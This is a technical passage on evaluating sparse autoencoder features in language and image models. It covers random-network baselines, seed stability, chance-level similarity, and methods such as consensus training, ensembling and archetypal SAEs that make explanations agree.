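For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from examples, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. On the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomized versions have a consistent vector for each token, which the control lacks even though it has all the trained weights. High explanation scores therefore seem to depend more on consistent token vectors than on anything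 the rest of the network has learned.

A random network can preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which few concepts are present. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions change, but the sparse code $z$ does not, so an SAE can still find it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network may make its inputs easier to describe sparsely, but they do not determine whether this effect or the preservation of $z$ matters more in transformers.

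The explanations may still have been right. One latent in an untrained Pythia fired on the word "trainers", and a description that mentions people who train others predicts this reasonably well. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned a concept of training.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. If $\pi(v)$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $v$, its token entropy is

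$$-\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v).$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or 2.08. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed lower in the randomized models. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. The noise control also had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality.

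Two earlier results seem to conflict with these. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for small randomized models such as Pythia-70m, so model size may explain the first result. To explain the second, they point out that language is sparse in a way that matches meaning, because a rare word usually marks a rare concept, while useful chess concepts need not be rare.

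Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that scoring choices unrelated to the features can change explanation scores, so comparing scores between papers would be risky here. Heap and colleagues used one scoring procedure for all five versions, so this problem does not explain the overlap. They tested only Pythia models, with one explaining model, and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

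Another test leaves the language model intact and randomizes parts of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for SAEs with parts frozen at random values and 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence even that the SAE has learned its directions.

### Stability on a random GPT-2

Many SAE features on a trained GPT-2 reappear with almost every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2 with the same SAE settings. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a study in which brain imaging appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon. The share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features dominated. This contrast with the trained network held over a wide range of similarity thresholds, not only at 0.7.

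Explanation scores could still be high on the random model, but they need careful interpretation because each score is the share of correct yes-or-no predictions on 14 passages per feature. According to the paper, 12 of these passages were chosen for strong activation or by importance sampling. If the feature fires on all 12, always answering "yes" scores at least 0.86. Heap and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because their noise control scored near chance under the same procedure.

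An explanation score measures whether a description predicts where one latent fires, while stability measures whether the activations and the training objective lead other runs to the same latent. A latent for "trainers" in a random network can therefore have an excellent explanation and still be missing from the next run.

If random networks preserve information about tokens, every run could learn the same tokens, so it is not obvious why stability should collapse. One possible reason is that the SAE had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so different runs may have learned different tokens. If so, larger SAEs on the random network should agree more. Low stability would then result from limited capacity and would not show that the features are absent from the activations.

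The control rules out the explanation that this SAE recipe produces stable features from any network that reads English text. It does not show that the trained model's stable features come from its later computations, because random initialization also removes the learned embeddings. Heap and colleagues' version, which keeps the learned embeddings and randomizes the other weights, would separate these causes. Their results also suggest matching the size of the trained weights, since networks randomized this way resembled trained ones more closely than networks at initialization did. Stability might fall less under that stricter control.

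### How similar random dictionaries are

Two random dictionaries also contain some latents that point in similar directions, so a similarity score is hard to judge without knowing the score expected by chance. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.036 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

Nearest-neighbour matching keeps the best of $m$ such similarities. About one of them exceeds $c$ when

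$$m\,\big[1 - \Phi(c\sqrt{n})\big] = 1,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For $m = 16{,}384$, the bracket has to equal 0.000061, which happens at $c\sqrt{n} = 3.84$ and gives $c = 0.14$. The same calculation for larger models gives lower values:

| Model | Dimensions | Latents | Best match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 |
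| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.07 |

The threshold of 0.7 is far above all of these values. Two random GPT-2 dictionaries have about 268 million pairs of latents between them, and the probability that any pair reaches 0.7 is below $10^{-100}$. The shared features found on trained models are therefore not chance matches between random directions. In the planted tests with eight dimensions, however, random dictionaries scored about 0.6.

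Uniformly random directions are a lenient baseline for average scores, however, because real decoder vectors are not spread evenly. Suppose every vector in both dictionaries has a similarity of 0.5 to one common direction and is otherwise random. Any two vectors then have an average similarity of $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and the best match among 16,384 rises to about 0.36. On Pythia, the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33, more than twice the chance level of about 0.15. A common direction like this could produce that average even if the dictionaries shared no concepts.

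An earlier post, *Research update: sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, compared an SAE on a small language model with larger dictionaries and found that its poorly matched features had the same distribution of similarities as random vectors. The simple calculation therefore described chance well for those features.

Agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings needs a null control as well. Paulo and Belrose initialize the decoder as the transpose of the encoder, so both matchings in two untrained SAEs would use the same vectors and pick the same partners. Every latent would then pass the first part of their rule, and only the requirement that similarity be at least 0.7 would reject these pairs. Ghosh and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory, where agreement on a partner does not imply that the two latents point in similar directions.

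### Agreement measured against chance

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) applies this idea to training by reporting each stability score next to the score of random dictionaries under the same metric. When SAEs trained with limited computation on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of chance. For GPT-2, 1.5% of the chance level would be about 0.002. Good reconstruction is therefore possible before two runs detectably agree on directions.

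Longer training made decoder vectors more similar, but agreement in when the latents fire and what they do lagged behind. The paper therefore recommends reporting several measures together. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Nine seeds give 36 pairs, but each seed appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects eight results, and counting the pairs as independent would overstate the evidence.

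In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the similarity between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level. Chance similarity in that 128-dimensional model must therefore be about 0.30. Liu's formula for chance similarity matched simulations to within 0.03%.

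On Pythia-410M, SAEs of different sizes reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance after enough training. These multiples look better than 2.44, but the scales differ. With chance at 0.30, perfect agreement is only 3.3 times chance. In Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, chance is about 0.12 for a dictionary of several thousand latents, so 4.7 times chance is a similarity of only about 0.56. A fairer comparison measures how far a score $s$ has moved from chance $s_0$ towards 1:

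$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

By this measure, the arithmetic model scores 0.61 and Pythia-410M at most about 0.50.

A score far above chance can still be an artefact. When Liu used a technique that restarts latents that have stopped firing, similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later fell below the level reached without the technique. One common version points the restarted latents at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two runs on the same data could pick similar inputs and so briefly share directions, though this may not be the whole cause. Measuring agreement again later in training exposed the problem, which a comparison with random dictionaries would have missed because random dictionaries have no training history in common.

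### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

SAEs can also share starting weights. The Gemma Scope SAEs were initialised with the same seed, so Paulo and Belrose question the matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between neighbouring layers.

Suppose latent 12 starts with the same vector in two SAEs, and after training each version still has a similarity of $r$ to that vector. If training moved them in unrelated directions, their similarity to each other is $r^2$. With $r = 0.84$, this is 0.71, so the pair would count as a match at the usual threshold even though the similarity comes from the shared starting vector and not from anything the two layers have in common. A dead latent hardly moves during training, so with a shared seed it would match almost perfectly.

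Some of the matches may still be genuine, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves much of its content in place. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Shared starting weights would tend to increase matches in both groups, so they do not easily explain the difference.

Comparing the positions of matched latents in their lists is an easy way to check whether a shared seed influenced the matching between published SAEs. Without a common start, a latent's match in another SAE with 16,384 latents would have the same position about once in 16,384 cases. A much higher rate in Gemma Scope would show that the seed had influenced the matching. It would not prove the matches false, because a common start could also lead two SAEs to learn the same real feature in the same position. Measuring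 how many matches remain without a common start would require retraining the SAE for one of the two layers from a different seed.

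## Methods that make explanations agree

Starting two SAE runs from the same seed makes them agree more without making either more accurate. Researchers have developed less crude ways to raise agreement, such as averaging attributions, retraining the model, or limiting what an SAE can learn. All of them are open to the objection that agreement is no longer an independent check on the result if the procedure was designed to produce it.

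How much evidence is lost depends on how much the procedure increases agreement among false results. Suppose two ordinary SAE runs share 80% of the real features they learn and 20% of the artefacts. A match then multiplies the odds that a feature is real by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. If a penalty on dissimilar latents raises these shares to 95% and 90%, a match multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.06. The new dictionaries may be better than the old ones, but matching latents are little evidence of that.

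Methods that make explanations agree can also make them more accurate. Averaging does this by cancelling errors that are independent of each other, and a constraint that makes runs agree can do it if the constraint is true of the model. Agreement alone cannot confirm that the errors are independent or that the constraint is true.

### Averaging attributions

Suppose income contributed 10 points to an applicant's credit score, and four methods estimate this contribution as 14, 11, 13 and 10. All four share an error of +2, and their individual errors are +2, −1, +1 and −2. The average estimate is 12 because the individual errors cancel and the shared error remains.

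Individual errors seldom cancel exactly. If they are independent with standard deviation $s$, and the shared error is $b$, the average of $n$ methods has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With $b = 2$ and $s = 2$, the typical (root-mean-square) values are:

| Methods averaged | Gap between two such averages | Error of each average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
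| 16 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Averaging 100 methods cut the gap tenfold but the error by less than a third, so someone who judged accuracy by the gap would overestimate the improvement. The methods could share an error like this if they all treated correlated input features as independent.

Averaging also assumes that the methods estimate the same quantity. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2 + x_1$, averaging occlusion's $(6, 3)$ with the Shapley value's $(4.5, 1.5)$ gives each variable three quarters of the interaction, a rule that follows from neither method. In the loan-denial example, the two explanations scored the bankruptcy +0.50 and −0.60. Both ranked it first, but its average of −0.05 puts it last. A filter by Roy and colleagues, which reports only top-ranked features whose signs match, would omit the bankruptcy. Either way, the applicant would not learn that the methods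 conflicted over the entry they both ranked first.

*Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) proposes AGREE, a weighted average of explanations that gives more weight to robust methods. To explain a loan denial, AGREE finds the most similar applicant whom the model approved, then the denied applicant closest to that person. It creates a series of artificial applicants between the original applicant and this second denied applicant, and explains each one with every method. A method gets a high weight if its explanations change about as quickly as the applicants do. AGREE requires many more explanations than a plain average.

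AGREE gives the user one explanation, which hides the disagreement without making the underlying methods agree. Pirie reports that AGREE worked well on data from the oil and gas industry, where reducing disagreement helped detect false alerts, but gives no figure for how much agreement increased.

The study measured faithfulness separately, using infidelity. Infidelity is the squared difference between the actual change in output when the input is changed and the change predicted from the scores. The weighted and plain averages did best, ahead of the median and the single most robust explanation. The two averages performed similarly when the methods were equally robust.

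However, infidelity favours averages, because an average explanation can never have a higher infidelity than the mean of its members' infidelities. If two methods overestimate a change by 3 and by 1, their squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. The average explanation overestimates it by 2, for a squared error of 4. The best member may still have a lower infidelity than the average, as it does here. Weighting methods by robustness doesn't remove an error they share. An edge detector's output changes with the image, so it might get a high weight even though it ignores the model.

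### Training the model for consensus

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* keeps the attribution methods as they are and changes the network. During training, it compares two explanations of each prediction and minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $s$ is the correlation between the two rankings, and $p$ is the correlation between the raw scores. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but agreement has to lower the loss for training to encourage it.)

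The two explanations are the gradient and integrated gradients. The researchers expected the loss to push the network towards a linear function, because a linear function has the same gradient all along the path from the baseline.

They tested small networks on three tabular datasets. With $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients on California Housing rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. The cost in accuracy was below two percentage points on each dataset:

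| Dataset | Ordinary network | Consensus-trained network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

On California Housing, the small loss in accuracy is about half of the network's advantage over logistic regression. When the researchers rewarded only the correlation between raw scores, with the same $\lambda$, accuracy on this dataset fell to 80.3%, below that of logistic regression.

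To check that the explanations were still informative, the researchers added random features to the data and counted how often at least one reached the top five. On Bank Marketing, the rate for SmoothGrad fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. On California Housing, the rate rose for five of the six attribution methods, including from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP. All these rates are far below the 98% or more expected by chance, so the explanations had not become meaningless. But the test cannot detect errors in the order of the real features.

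The consensus-trained networks became more linear. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made networks similarly linear but barely increased agreement, so linearity alone does not explain the gain in agreement from consensus training. This makes sense because the gradient and several other methods disagree even on a linear model.

Consensus training replaces the old network with one that is easier to explain. If a lender denied a loan using the old network, an explanation of the new one doesn't give the reasons for that denial. The two networks can also make different predictions even when their accuracy is similar. For California Housing, they are wrong on 15.1% and 16.8% of cases, so their predictions could differ on up to 32%.

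A lender who uses the new network avoids this problem, because the explanations then describe the model that makes the decisions. The lender is then choosing between models, and should also consider one simple enough to read directly. On California Housing, logistic regression would lose another 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

### Constraining sparse autoencoders

Agreement between SAEs can be optimised directly. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs in parallel and penalise differences between their latents. Their method, mutual feature regularization, adds a penalty proportional to the average over all pairs of SAEs of

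$$1 - \text{MMCS},$$

where MMCS is the mean maximum cosine similarity. It also restarts an SAE with new random weights if too many latents are inactive early in training.

The researchers first tested whether shared latents are more likely to be correct. They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions and trained two ordinary SAEs. A latent's similarity to its match in the other SAE correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. However, each SAE had a cluster of latents, about 15 in some runs and 5 in others, that closely matched latents in the other SAE but no true feature. Runs can therefore share artefacts even without being trained to agree.

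Mutual feature regularization removed this cluster and recovered more of the planted features. That is good evidence for the method on these data, because the comparison with the planted features does not depend on agreement.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together, each with a different number of active latents. The penalty reduced the reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132 with 6 active latents but increased it from 0.00105 to 0.00114 with 30. All these SAEs were poor because they were trained on only two million tokens. Putting their reconstructions into GPT-2 raised its prediction loss from 3.12 to between 9.4 and 10.8, so the results may not apply to a well-trained SAE. The method also multiplies the training compute by the number of SAEs.

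**Archetypal SAEs.** In an ordinary SAE, a decoder vector can point in any direction. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each one to be close to a weighted average of real activations:

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $D$ are the decoder vectors, and the rows of $C$ are the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations. These centres stay fixed during training. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation. The main extra computation is clustering the activations beforehand.

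On DINOv2, an image model, the average similarity between runs after one-to-one matching rose from 0.542 for TopK SAEs to 0.927. Explained variance was almost unchanged, at 89.5% and 89.3%.

Part of this gain may come from runs starting with the same decoder, as the Gemma Scope SAEs did. In the paper's pseudocode, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so runs with the same cluster centres would have the same initial decoder. Clustering the data separately for each run and starting from a random $W$ would test this. The decoder vectors are also less spread out than in a TopK SAE, which raises the similarity expected by chance, though probably not to near 0.927.

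Fel and colleagues also measured correctness in two ways that do not rely on agreement. First, they made collages of four objects, passed them through an image model, and tested whether a single latent could indicate that an object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 0.81 for TopK SAEs to 0.94. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on how many objects a dataset contained. Second, they compared the decoder vectors with the directions an image classifier uses to recognise each class. For ResNet50 and the largest dictionary, the average similarity of the best match doubled from 0.31 to 0.62.

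These results support the second reply to the objection, that a constraint can improve accuracy if it is true of the model. In the example of coloured shapes, subtracting the average activation and then averaging over all blue shapes cancels the shapes and leaves only the direction for blue, so the constraint allows the correct dictionary. But if blue occurs only on squares, no average can separate blue from square. Averaging may also dilute rare features, because each cluster centre averages thousands of activations and only a few of them contain the feature.

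The constraint may not suit every model either. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs. Its loss covers every possible dictionary size rather than a few chosen ones, so the first latent has to be useful alone, the first two together, and so on.

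A fixed order does not by itself make the matched latents more similar, because matching already ignores order. Any gain in similarity must come from how the loss changes what the latents represent.

On data with 100 planted features, the average results were:

| | TopK | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between seeds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Similarity to the planted features | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The TopK runs resembled each other more than they resembled the ground truth, so agreement between seeds is not always a lower bound on recovery. The ordered SAEs improved much more in recovery than in agreement. But in a second test based on Song and colleagues' planted data, the ordered SAEs were about as consistent as other types and reconstructed the data worse.

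On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs were less similar across seeds on average than Matryoshka SAEs, although their first thousand or so latents were more consistent. The ordered SAEs also had slightly worse reconstruction.

Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that the best ordered SAE is the true dictionary, sorted by frequency, if the spark condition holds and activations are non-negative. The theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose two features of strength 1 have a similarity of 0.9 and never occur together. Suppose also that only one latent can be active at a time, and that the loss gives equal weight to the reconstruction from the first latent alone and the reconstruction from both. When the second feature occurs, the correct code activates only the second latent, so its error is 1 with the first latent alone and 0 with both, which averages 0.5. Activating the first latent at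 strength 0.9 instead gives an error of 0.19 in both cases, so the wrong code has the lower loss.

*Aligned Training* (2026) requires the encoder and decoder vectors of each latent to have an inner product of 1, which adds no parameters. In ordinary sparse autoencoders, this product is near zero for many latents, which the paper describes as uninterpretable noise. With this constraint, the paper reports better reconstruction, greater consistency across seeds and almost no dead latents. Fewer dead latents could account for part of the gain in consistency.

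Cho and colleagues (2025) instead change the text used to train the SAEs. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, they argue that outside text can be unlike the model's training data, and they report that SAEs trained on the model's own output are more stable across seeds. The model's output may also be less varied, which could raise agreement by leaving out activations that only unusual prompts produce, and those may be the activations that matter to an auditor.

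### Combining several runs

Another approach is to train SAEs as usual and then combine them. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs trained from different seeds. The latents remain separate, and the paper proves that the ensemble is equivalent to one SAE containing all the latents, with each activation divided by $J$. Eight SAEs therefore produce a dictionary eight times as large for people to read, with many near-duplicates. In a second version, called boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed.

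The researchers compared these ensembles with single SAEs of the same total size on three language models, and report better reconstruction and stability for the ensembles. They measured stability by nearest neighbours, which can raise the score without any change in the individual SAEs. Suppose half of the latents reappear in every run and the other half have a 10% chance of reappearing in any one run. Two single runs then share 55% of their latents. Between two ensembles of eight runs, the share is

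$$0.5 + 0.5\,(1 - 0.9^8) \approx 0.78.$$

The larger ensemble has had more chances to include a match. Gadgil and colleagues tested whether the ensembles were more useful, and report that they outperformed a single SAE at detecting concepts and removing spurious correlations. These tests don't depend on agreement, but they don't show that each latent represents a real feature. Averaging also keeps errors that all the runs share. If every SAE has a "starts with S" latent that fails on "short", the ensemble will fail on it too.

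Gerasimov and colleagues keep the dictionary at its original size. They collect the decoder vectors from several GPT-2 runs, drop any with a similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and estimate how often each remaining feature reappears. They use the 16,384 most frequent features as the starting decoder of a new SAE, which they train briefly on about two million tokens.

The resulting SAEs had few unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. SAEs built from the least frequent features did much worse, and worse than an SAE trained from random weights for just as long. Reweighting the reconstruction error so that directions with little variance count more also reduced instability, but explained variance fell substantially. The pool avoids this loss. It requires training several SAEs, but a modest number is enough.

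The researchers also compared the new SAE with a standard one on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Standard | Built from frequent features |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Two scores rose and two fell, so the method improved stability without clearly changing usefulness. None of these benchmarks compares the latents with a known dictionary, and a distortion that every run learns would be among the features most likely to enter the new SAE.

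Choosing features for their stability also makes the estimates too optimistic when there are few runs. With four runs, a feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each other run would appear in all three 12.5% of the time. Testing the chosen features on new runs would give a fairer estimate.

### What a stable dictionary leaves out

All the selected features started with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, but brief training made some less stable, and they fell below that level. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help reconstruction and are not just random artefacts. In their planted data, keeping only stable latents would have removed the SAE's imperfect traces of the real features that shared a plane.

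Stability filters are most likely to remove rare features, because unstable features fire less often on average. Losing rare features would not much change explained variance or scores on benchmarks built around common concepts. But a lost feature might represent a dangerous behaviour that the model shows only in unusual circumstances, or concern one of the minority groups or less common languages that Song and colleagues warn about. The sample of unstable features on GPT-2 includes several that fire on particular surnames, which could matter to someone checking whether a model treats people differently by name. These experiments do not measure how often stability filters remove such features.

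An auditor can reduce this loss by keeping the discarded features in a separate list. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of learning a rare feature. The chance that at least one of 20 runs finds it is 88% ($1 - 0.9^{20}$), but the feature would rank far below those that reappear in every run. The full pool is better for finding something rare, although the short, stable dictionary better describes what the model usually does. The pool will also contain more artefacts, so the auditor would need to test any suspicious latent by intervening on the model.
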